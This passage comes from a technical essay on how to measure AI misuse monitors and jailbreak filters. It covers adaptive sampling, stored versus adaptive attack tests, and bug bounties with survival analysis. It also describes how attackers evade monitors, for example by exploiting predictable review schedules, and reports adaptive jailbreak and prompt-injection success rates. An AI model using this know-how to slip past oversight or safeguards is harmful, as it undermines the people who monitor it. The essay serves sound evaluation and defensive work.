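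*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the current value without an explicit window. The method breaks the observations down into patterns at different time scales, discards those small enough to be noise, and rebuilds the latest value from the rest. Some versions can follow a trend that a plain average would blur. This helps if the detection rate has been falling steadily, though attackers may not continue the trend. Another option is to give old data less weight instead of dropping it. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) shows that the best weights depend on the same trade-off between noise and drift.

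A developer with few attacks will probably have to choose D by judgement, but a moderate mistake reduces accuracy only slightly. If the true drift is two points a week and the developer plans for one or four, the error rises from 6.2 points to about 7. Underestimating the drift has a larger effect on the stated precision, because a developer who assumes one point a week will report an error of about 5 points when it could be 7.

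### Sampling traffic while attackers watch

The drift results let the detection rate change, but they assume that the changes don't depend on which attacks enter the developer's data. In Helmbold and Long's model, for example, an adversary chooses the whole sequence of rules before the learner sees anything. Real attackers may learn which of their requests a reviewer examined, perhaps because the company closed the account soon afterwards, and choose their next requests accordingly.

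*The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) studies this as a game. An attacker sends n items one at a time, and a sampler decides at random whether to keep each one. In Bernoulli sampling, every item has the same fixed chance of being kept. In reservoir sampling, the sample has a fixed size k. The sampler keeps the first k items, then keeps the i-th item with probability k/i, replacing a random item in the sample. After each decision, the attacker sees the whole sample and chooses the next item. The attacker wins if the final sample misrepresents the stream, meaning that at least one set from an agreed collection of sets has a share of the sample that differs from its share of the stream by more than ε.

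If the collection contains only one set, as when a developer decides in advance to estimate only what share of blocked requests were legitimate, seeing the sample helps the attacker very little. A reservoir sample of 2 ln(2/δ)/ε² items gives an answer within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the attacker does. An answer within five percentage points at 95% confidence requires about 2,950 items by this formula. The standard calculation for traffic that doesn't react gives only 385, but both numbers grow in proportion to 1/ε². Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that, apart from a constant factor, their sample size is necessary even when the attacker chooses everything in advance.

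The proof works because attackers choose what to send but can't influence the next random decision. Suppose the sampler keeps one request in ten and counts each legitimate request it keeps as ten. Whenever another legitimate request arrives, the estimated total has a one-in-ten chance of rising by ten, so on average it rises by one, as the true total does. The gap between the estimate and the truth is therefore a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value is always its current value. Each step is small compared with the whole stream, so the gap is unlikely to grow large. Woodruff and Zhou (2026) work through the argument for both kinds of sampling in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*.

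The guarantee fails if attackers can predict the random decisions. If a company reviews every hundredth request, an attacker who discovers the pattern can send harmful requests in between. Reviewing a fixed random set of accounts has a similar weakness, because an attacker who finds an account outside the set can keep using it.

### Asking many questions of one sample

A developer may want one sample to answer many questions at once, such as what share of requests came from each country or scored above each possible threshold. If the traffic doesn't react, the necessary sample size is a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², where d is the VC dimension of the collection of sets. Against an attacker who sees the sample, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that a reservoir of this size is enough:

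k = 2(ln|R| + ln(2/δ))/ε²

Here |R| is the number of sets in the collection. The formula comes from applying the result for one question to every set and dividing the permitted chance of failure among them. The number of items needed grows slowly, with the logarithm of |R|. At the same precision and confidence as before, a thousand questions require about 8,500 items and a million require about 14,000.

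Some increase in sample size is unavoidable, as a simple attack shows. The attacker sends numbers between 0 and 1, starting with 0.5. If the sampler keeps a number, the attacker stays above it from then on, and otherwise below it, always sending the midpoint of the remaining range. Every number in a Bernoulli sample is then smaller than every number outside it, so the sample's median can be far from the stream's. The sample still gives the right share of numbers below any threshold chosen beforehand, such as 0.5. It fails for a threshold taken from the sample itself, such as its largest number, because the whole sample lies at or below that number while most of the stream may lie above it.

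The sets in this example are ranges that run up to a threshold. Their VC dimension is 1, so a modest sample would be enough to answer the question for every threshold if the traffic didn't react. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev regard the attack as mainly theoretical, because each number needs about as many binary digits as there are items in the stream. A long prompt can hold that much information, but the attacker would still have to find out after every request whether the sampler had kept it.

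Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) later showed, in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, that the sample size needed against adaptive attackers depends on the Littlestone dimension rather than ln|R|. This measure comes from online learning, in which a learner predicts labels one at a time for examples chosen by an adversary. It is the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best learner when some set in the collection always gives the right labels. Alon and colleagues prove that a fixed sample size can work against adaptive attackers, for streams of any length, exactly when this dimension is finite, which is also exactly when the collection can be learned online.

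The number of questions can therefore be a misleading guide to the sample size needed. Suppose a bank asks whether any single card accounts for more than 5% of its suspicious payments. This involves a question about every card, but the Littlestone dimension is 1, so the necessary sample doesn't grow with the number of cards. Thresholds on a risk score with unlimited precision have infinite dimension, but rounding the score to a hundred possible values reduces it to about six.

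Suppose reviewers search a sample for patterns and notice that an unusually large share of the wrongly blocked requests are in one language. They might have noticed a pattern in any of thousands of other features, so the 2,950 items that were enough for one planned question may not be enough to trust this result. It is usually less work for developers to treat the pattern as a new question and draw another random sample than to start with a sample large enough for every pattern they might look for.

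Checking a reservoir sample repeatedly as traffic arrives requires only a slightly larger sample than checking it once at the end. To keep the sample representative throughout, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev add terms to the sample-size bound that grow with ln(1/ε) and ln(ln n), and ln(ln n) is less than 3 for a million items. Testing a claim about the monitor at every check is a different problem that requires anytime-valid methods.

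Even a perfectly representative sample describes only past traffic, so the cube-root limit still applies when a developer uses the sample to judge the current detection rate. Rare attacks are also a problem, because the guarantee measures error as a share of all sampled items, and 2,950 random requests from the running example's traffic would contain 0.3 attacks on average. Audits can avoid this problem by sampling suspicious requests at a higher, known rate.

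## What does a score on a fixed set of attacks show?

A developer who has too few live attacks can test a monitor on stored ones. Running 3,000 stored attacks takes an afternoon, and if the monitor catches them all, the 3/n rule puts its miss rate below 0.1%. However, that bound applies only to the mix of attacks in the set, and the people who wrote them were trying to get past something other than this monitor.

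*Gandalf the Red* (2025), a study of security for language-model applications, gives the distribution of attackers' sessions two subscripts, one for the model and one for the defence, because a new defence changes what attackers send. A stored set of attacks comes from sessions with an older model and a different defence, or with no defence. A score on it therefore estimates the detection rate against attackers who haven't reacted to this monitor. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), most security tests of AI agents use a fixed attack strategy, and most published results leave out the false positive rate.

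### Malware from the wrong year

Malware researchers have faced a version of this problem. Published F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate) for Android malware classifiers were as high as 0.99. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) re-tested two of these classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware.

They started with the usual method, ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data at random into ten parts and tests the classifier on each part after training it on the other nine. DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the researchers trained both classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Malware comes in families of close variants, and a random split puts some members of nearly every family in the training data, including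 families that would not have existed yet in real use.

Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for a realistic test:

- Every training sample must be older than every test sample.
- The malware and the legitimate apps in each test period must come from the same period. Otherwise a classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by the Android functions they use.
- The share of malware in the test set must match its share in the real world, which they put at about 10% for Android apps.

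Breaking the last rule can hide the whole effect of time. With 90% malware in both the training and the test data, the time-ordered F1 scores were 0.94 and 0.96, because a higher base rate of malware raises precision and therefore F1.

The researchers also scored each month separately and took the area under the resulting curve, scaled so that a perfect score every month gives 1. MaMaDroid had the best published score of the three systems compared, but on this measure it came last over 24 months with 0.32, behind DREBIN with 0.58 and a deep-learning system with 0.64. Scoring each month separately requires far more attacks than the ten a week in the running example.

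Some studies still split their data into training and test sets at random. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), a detector classified every test prompt correctly on such a split, but 70.1% of those prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. The researchers conclude that the perfect score can't show how well the detector handles types of attack missing from its training data.

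Time-ordered testing shows how a monitor's score changes over time when attackers aren't targeting that monitor. The people writing malware in 2015 were presumably trying to evade commercial antivirus products, and had little reason to evade two academic classifiers. If phone makers had installed DREBIN on every handset, the malware of 2016 might have been different, and the score of 0.58 could have overstated how well DREBIN would perform.

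### Twelve defences, attacked again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads). In most of the original papers, the reported attack success rates were near zero, measured with stored attacks or generic automated ones. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack method to suit each defence and ran it in a loop that proposed an attack, scored the result and revised the attack. Success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences, including one where the published rate was 2% and the new rate was 96%.

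Four of the defences were filters that flag planted instructions. The table shows how they performed when placed in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a test in which an agent carries out office and travel tasks. The stored attack is a template supplied with the test. The adaptive search had up to 800 attempts per scenario, and the last column covers only the scenarios where that search succeeded.

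| Filter | Stored attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard has a perfect score on the stored attack. It still helped against the adaptive search, since attackers failed more often and needed more than three times as many attempts. But the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without a filter. The stored attack never succeeded against another model, GPT-5 Mini, even with no filter, so a filter that did nothing would have scored 100%. The adaptive search succeeded against the same unprotected model 75% of the time.

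Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. The best single participant to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%.

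The same thing had already happened in research on image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading conference and got around seven of them with attacks adapted to each.

### Learning or just trying again?

If a monitor catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one through, even without learning anything from the failures. A monitor that misses only 5% of attempts can therefore have an attack success rate above 90%. The success rate in an adaptive test depends on both how many attempts the attacker makes and what the attacker learns from them, so a developer who wants to know what stored attacks leave out needs to separate the two effects.

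*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) comes closest to doing so. Its benchmark, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, has 21 scenarios in which one language model tries to manipulate another into breaking a rule, such as revealing a password. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and remembers earlier rounds, but the defender does not. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in a total of 945 contests.

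In the first round alone, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% of the time against Gemini. Over 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini. (Jain and colleagues' conference abstract gives slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.) The rates were still climbing at round 15, so a longer test would probably have produced higher rates.

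Repetition alone could explain much of this increase. At the first-round success rate against Gemini, fifteen independent tries would succeed at least once about 13% of the time. Attacks on each of the other two models failed in all 315 first rounds, but the true success rate could still be nearly 1%, which would also give about 13% over fifteen tries. A separate experiment on three scenarios provides better evidence of learning. Attackers who could look back at their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same number of attempts but no memory won none.

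Jain and colleagues also replayed 62 successful attack sequences three times against each of the three models. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% against the other two. Transfer also depended on direction. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. A system can therefore look strong against a stored set of attacks simply because they were developed against a different system.

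The defending models in this benchmark had no separate monitor. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found the same gap in monitors placed around Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly protected open model. One monitor, which read the model's internal activity, blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful requests but none of 300 prompts from an automated search that took the monitor into account.

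### Different attackers, different scores

An adaptive test measures a monitor against one kind of attacker, and another kind may do much better. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the first automated search succeeded only 3% of the time against a guard model (a language model trained to classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe), making the guard model by far the strongest of seven safeguards under that search. A second search, using a different method and about a thirtieth as many attempts, succeeded against it 19% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that three attacking models together produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, though with three times as many contests.

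Scores from separate tests are also hard to combine. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six of the safeguards one at a time and counted the harmful requests that got past every one, which implied a 47% success rate for attacks on all six together. When they attacked the combined safeguards, the rate was 57%. All seven safeguards together also refused 83% of a set of harmless prompts, compared with a predicted 60%, partly because some safeguards change the model's input and so cause refusals that none of them causes alone.

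### What stored attacks are good for

A developer can compare monitors fairly by testing them on the same stored attacks at the same false positive rate. The rates need to match because any monitor can catch more attacks by flagging more activity overall.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, compared 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 records of AI agents at work. The attacks were either prompt injections or harmful jobs that a user had split into innocent-looking requests. The researchers allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of harmless records. One monitor, which judged the overall intent of the conversation, caught 96% of the split-up jobs. On injections, it was close to guessing, and no threshold brought its false positive rate below 63%. The same underlying model caught 94% of the split-up jobs and 99.7% of the injections when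 told to judge the agent's latest action instead.

A difference that large can help a developer choose between two designs. But Pramod and colleagues warn that their benchmark does not measure robustness to an intentional adversary. Which of two monitors scores higher can also depend on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed's likelihood filter, which looks for improbable text, blocked every prompt that carried one stored suffix but none of the fluent prompts from their first search.

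Stored attacks can also reveal known methods that a monitor misses. A poor score on them is stronger evidence than a good one. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) argues that a defence can't be considered robust against adaptive attacks if it fails against publicly circulating ones.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) looked for such gaps in four jailbreak detectors that read a language model's internal activity. The study ran 12 families of published jailbreaks against each detector on four models. AUROC, the usual summary score, is the chance that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random legitimate prompt. In 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model, the detector had an AUROC of at least 0.85 on at least one family but caught less than 20% of that family's attacks at a false positive rate of about 5%.

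This can happen when the scores of a family's attacks cluster just below the threshold. If every attack in a family scores higher than 94% of legitimate prompts and lower than the rest, the AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that flags the top 5% of legitimate prompts catches none of the attacks. For one family, a detector called MTK caught 11% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%. When the false positive rate was limited to 1%, no detector caught more than 42% of attacks on average across the 12 families.

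Rerunning the whole set after each change to a monitor can show whether the monitor now misses attacks it used to catch. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of reference examples. On Llama-3, it caught only 0.2% of attacks from one family. When Tehabsim and colleagues added examples of that family to the bank, the rate rose to 100%, but the average detection rate for the other 11 families fell from 79% to 73%. On another model, Mistral, the same change cut the average for the other families from 47% to 10%.

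Stored data are more reliable for measuring false positives than for measuring detection, because ordinary users aren't trying to evade the monitor. The data still have to resemble real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, but at that threshold it flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the model. After they reset the threshold using real users' prompts, MTK's average detection rate on Llama-2 fell from 97% to 57%. Most of its apparent advantage had come from a threshold that flagged about a quarter of real users' harmless prompts.

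### Do adaptive tests assume too much?

Some security researchers object that adaptive tests give attackers knowledge and access that real attackers wouldn't have. Many of these tests use gradients, which show how to change an input to lower a detector's score but require access to the detector's internals. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this objection about systems that detect intruders on computer networks. Outsiders can't see inside these systems and usually can't query them, and there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to evade one.

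The objection is weaker for chatbots and AI agents, which answer anyone who has an account. Most of the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* didn't use gradients, and the contest's participants didn't know which defences might be in place. Against MELON, a defence that relies on a hidden check, the search succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the defence and 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked. Even 76% is far above the near-zero rates typically reported for defences.

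Other assumptions favor the attacker more. The automated search received the filters' confidence scores, which a company doesn't have to reveal, and it could fail hundreds of times without losing access. A real attacker might lose an account after a few flagged attempts. Jain and colleagues found that memory alone helped defenders. In three scenarios, attacks succeeded 57% of the time against defenders without memory of earlier rounds and 31% of the time against defenders with it.

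Nasr and colleagues defend their assumptions by saying they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. A successful attack gives a lower bound on worst-case damage, because a better attacker could only do more, but a failed attack gives no upper bound. Neither result predicts how the defence will perform in ordinary use, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can still block some unsophisticated attackers.

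To predict a monitor's performance in ordinary use, a developer would also need to know what share of attackers adapt, because the detection rate depends on that share. Neither kind of test can measure it, and it may rise as more attackers hear what gets through.

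## What can red-teaming and bug bounties measure?

To test a monitor against attackers who adapt, developers can hire red-teamers or run a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for each weakness they report. These attackers change their approach after each failure, which makes the share of attempts blocked hard to interpret. Someone might fail 3,000 times, find a method that works, and then succeed almost every time. The share blocked over the whole campaign would depend mostly on when that person stopped.

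A more natural measure is how many hours, attempts or dollars an attacker needs to get past the safeguards for the first time. This is also more relevant to a developer worried about someone learning to make a weapon, because an attacker may need only one reliable method.

Many public comparisons still use single attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards of each of 54 models. In November 2026, the chance for questions about chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of success after about 50 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, so these percentages are better for ranking models than for estimating how many attempts an attacker would need.

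### A private programme and a public challenge

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large test of Anthropic's jailbreak filter. The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. To qualify, a single method had to get answers to all ten questions in a set about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Over two months, 183 people actively took part. The researchers estimate from usage logs and participants' own reports that these people spent a total of 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417).

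Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Of the 113 reports submitted, nine contained answers to more than six questions. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report had answers to more than five. One report had seemed to answer all ten because a fault in how Anthropic deployed the filter let some text through after the filter had flagged it. A real attacker could have used that fault too, so a developer that wants to test the whole system should count it as a break.

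If participants find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour of work, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of one per 1,600 hours, or one per 1,100 if they worked only 3,242 hours. This bound applies to a prototype that was impractical to deploy because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its safety monitor that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. It estimates that the 339 participants who answered at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

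The two tests don't show whether the prototype or the public version was harder to break, even though only the public test produced a universal jailbreak. One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from one per 660 hours to one per 146,000. Much of that range also fits the private programme's null result. The estimate also depends on whose hours are counted. Including everyone who tried the challenge raises the total to 13,960 people and more than 10,000 hours.

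Conditions in the public challenge also differed from those a real attacker would face. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, but Anthropic points out that a real attacker could only find out by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have investigated users who kept triggering the filter and fixed the weaknesses those users found.

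### Twenty-one vulnerabilities in 1.7 million queries

Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions of the filter. The last-generation system checks the user's input and the model's output separately, while the exchange classifier reads them together. The two-stage system uses a classifier that needs little compute to pick out suspicious exchanges for a stronger one. The production system replaces that first classifier with one that reads the model's activations. A vulnerability again counts as high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

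| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The intervals assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution. If the true rate were at the upper limit, red-teamers would have a 2.5% chance of finding as few vulnerabilities as they did, and if it were at the lower limit, a 2.5% chance of finding as many. For the production system, finding one vulnerability is compatible with an expected number from 0.025 to 5.6.

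A rate of 0.015 per thousand lies inside all four intervals. Systems with overlapping intervals can still differ, but direct comparisons don't show a difference here. If all four systems had the same true rate, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about a quarter of the time. If the last-generation and production systems were equally vulnerable, at most one of their 14 vulnerabilities would be in the production system 15% of the time.

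The later systems may well be stronger, since the researchers designed them to fix weaknesses in the earlier one, but these counts can't show that they are. If the measured rates are right, red-teamers would have to send the production system about a million queries, five times as many as they did, to have a good chance of showing that it is less vulnerable than the last-generation system.

Discovery times don't show conclusively which system is hardest to break. On the last-generation system, four attacks answered all eight questions, and their finders reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. One attack answered all eight on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours to find on the two-stage system, and the only one found on the production system took 30 hours. Each figure comes from one to five attacks and excludes the time spent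 by people who found nothing.

The tests also differed in ways that could have changed the results:

- The last-generation system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Claude Opus 4, and the production system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 had little effect, because earlier work found that robustness depends mostly on the classifier.
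- For the last two systems, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and gave red-teamers the old ones to practise on.
- They also raised the top reward to $35,000 and cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. Red-teamers may then have spent less time on attacks that answered six or seven, which still counted as high-risk vulnerabilities.
- Queries no longer used up participants' credits. If this led people to send more queries with less thought, it would have lowered the number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries without making the filter any better.

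A developer could avoid most of these problems by assigning red-teamers at random to the systems and keeping the questions and rewards the same.

Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. No bounty participant had obtained answers as detailed as an unguarded model's on all eight questions. The bounty therefore measured what its participants could do, and more capable attackers already existed.

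The number of breaks also depends on how a break is defined. The last-generation system had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, but only four attacks got every question answered. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a common scale like the one security researchers use for software flaws. A shared scale would make counts from different companies easier to compare if the companies also reported effort in the same way.

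### A thousand attempts with one method

Suppose a red-teamer sends 1,000 prompts that use the same method with slightly different wording, and the monitor blocks them all. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the miss rate, but only for that method. The prompts are closer to one observation than to a thousand as evidence about other methods, like near-copies from one fraud campaign.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If there are n attempts in total, m attempts for each method, and a correlation of ρ between the outcomes of two attempts with the same method, the effective number of independent attempts is

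n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the outcomes of 1,000 attempts by a single method have a correlation of 0.1, they provide as much evidence as about ten independent attempts. At a correlation of 0.5, they provide as much as two. If the monitor always blocks the method or always misses it, the correlation is 1 and all 1,000 attempts provide only as much evidence as one.

The claim a developer can make about a monitor depends heavily on whether it counts attempts or methods. Suppose a campaign of 198,000 attempts uses 200 methods and the monitor blocks everything. Counting attempts gives an upper bound of 0.0015% on the miss rate. Counting methods gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the share of methods that get through, about a thousand times higher. Even that bound assumes that red-teamers choose methods much as real attackers would. If each red-teamer sticks to a few related ideas, it may be better to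 count red-teamers than methods.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula to decide which attempts share a method. The team, at the research organisation FAR.AI, assembled 1,500 jailbreaks from 67 building blocks. They define the similarity of two jailbreaks as the number of blocks the two share divided by the number that appear in either, leaving out blocks common to all 1,500. They then calculate how many distinct jailbreaks a group of successful ones amounts to. In the simplest case, ten equally successful jailbreaks count as ten if no two share a block, but as only 1.8 if every pair has a similarity of one half.

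This calculation is part of an estimate of how much an attacker would have to spend. The attacker tries jailbreaks in random order, screens each on eight harmful questions, and tests the promising ones on about a hundred. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on at least 75% of the questions in one of five domains, such as biology or hacking. If the successful jailbreaks are all versions of one idea, the estimated cost rises, because the attacker has to find that idea instead of any of several.

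Timm and colleagues tested four companies' leading models with 1,500 jailbreaks in June and July 2026. They chose 1,000 of the jailbreaks at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 from an expert | Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
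| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The averages in the last column are total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, without the correction for similarity. The gap between the models is far too large to be due to chance, so this kind of test can distinguish weak safeguards from much stronger ones.

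The cost depends heavily on who is searching for jailbreaks. Against Grok 4.5, 6% of the random jailbreaks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. Timm and colleagues note that their costs assume an attacker who has their tools, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices. They also left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, which can work better against strong safeguards but cost more to run. A score of zero on this test doesn't mean a model has no weaknesses. Claude Fable 5 scored zero a month after researchers bypassed its original hacking safeguards, although Anthropic had added a new classifier in between.

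### When a campaign ends without a break

If a red-teamer gives up after 100 hours without getting past the monitor, the developer knows only that this person would have needed more than 100 hours to do so. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Medical researchers often have the same problem, because some patients are still alive when a trial ends, and they handle it with methods called survival analysis.

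Suppose five red-teamers attack a monitor separately. Two of them break it, after 20 and 60 hours. The other three stop without breaking it, after 30, 80 and 100 hours. If breaks occur at a constant rate, the best estimate is the total effort divided by the number of breaks, or 290 / 2 = 145 hours per break. Averaging only the two successful times gives 40 hours, because it leaves out the 210 hours spent on failed attempts.

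The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the chance that the monitor is still unbroken without assuming a constant break rate. At each break, it multiplies the previous estimate by the share of active red-teamers who did not break the monitor at that point. At 20 hours, five people were working and one succeeded, so the estimate falls to 4/5. At 60 hours, three were still working and one succeeded, so it falls to 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%. The person who stopped after 30 hours counts only in the first step.

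The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's figure of 30 hours for the production system. The successful red-teamer reported spending that long, but all the red-teamers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. One break in 1,736 hours is compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 310 to 69,000 hours per break. The time to the first discovery also tends to fall as more people take part, because somebody is more likely to get lucky early.

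Even if nobody succeeds, survival analysis can give a lower limit on the effort required. Timm and colleagues estimate at 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in any one domain. Under the rule of three, the expected number of successes could be as high as three even when none are observed, so they calculate the cost as if three of the jailbreaks they tested had succeeded. The limit applies to an attacker who draws at random from the same pool, and one who searches better could spend much less.

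A constant success rate is often a poor assumption because red-teamers learn. In the public challenge, all four people who got through all eight questions did so in the last two of the seven days. If each success had been equally likely on any day, the chance of this would have been less than 1%. Participants needed time to work through the questions, and Anthropic announced cash prizes only on the third day, so the rate was bound to rise. Someone who stopped the challenge after five days and assumed a constant rate would have calculated an upper bound of 0.6 successes a day, but the actual rate over the next two days was two a day.

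Kaplan–Meier estimates have a different weakness because they assume that red-teamers who stop would have been as likely to break the monitor later as those who carry on. Red-teamers often quit because they are making no progress, while those with a promising idea keep going. The monitor will then look easier to break than it is for a typical red-teamer. Developers can reduce this problem by fixing the length of each campaign in advance and paying people to finish it.

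Comparing two monitors in this way requires many breaks. If the true times to a break differ by a factor of r and red-teamers divide their effort equally, a standard formula gives the total number of breaks needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln r)²

Detecting a doubling in the time it takes to break a monitor requires about 65 breaks, three times the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found in all four of Anthropic's tests combined. This number is hardest to reach for the best monitors, because red-teamers rarely break them.

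### Estimating the weaknesses nobody has found

Red-teamers' reports can also help a developer estimate how much remains to be discovered. The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimated the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind as f₁/n, where n is the number of observations so far and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

Suppose the monitor in the running example meets 100 confirmed attacks over ten weeks, and reviewers sort them into 15 methods, six of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next attack will use a new method is 6/100, or 6%. At ten attacks a week, the developer should expect a new method about every 12 days. If three of the methods appeared exactly twice, the approximate 95% interval for the 6% estimate is zero to 13%.

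The formula works because one of the 100 attacks, removed at random, can stand in for the next attack. Its method is missing from the other 99 only if it was the only attack of its kind, which is true of six of the 100.

Software testers use this estimate with fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to find flaws. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes it as a measure of "residual risk", the chance that an attacker will discover a vulnerability that the tester missed. It applies only to attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's. For a jailbreak filter, the estimate would describe the risk from people like the bounty's participants, but not from the experts who later broke Anthropic's two-stage system.

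If nobody has found a vulnerability, f₁ and the estimate are both zero, however short the test was. One solution is to count something more common than vulnerabilities. *STADS* (2018) applies the formula to the different paths that inputs take through a program. Red-teamers could count methods that get an answer to at least one question, since partial successes are much more common than complete ones. In Anthropic's public challenge, 339 people got an answer to the first question and four got an answer to the last.

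The formula assumes that every attempt comes from the same distribution, which isn't true of searchers who adapt. A fuzzer that uses feedback keeps the inputs that reached new parts of the program and generates variations on them, so its chance of finding a particular flaw can increase as it runs. *STADS* calls the resulting error adaptive bias, and *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) also addresses it.

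Red-teamers can create a large bias in the same way. Suppose they make 1,000 attempts with five familiar methods. If they use every method more than once, the estimated chance of a new method is zero. But if one attempt gets a partial answer and the red-teamers spend the next day building on it, the chance of a new method may be higher than at any earlier point in the campaign. The estimate won't reflect this until new methods appear.

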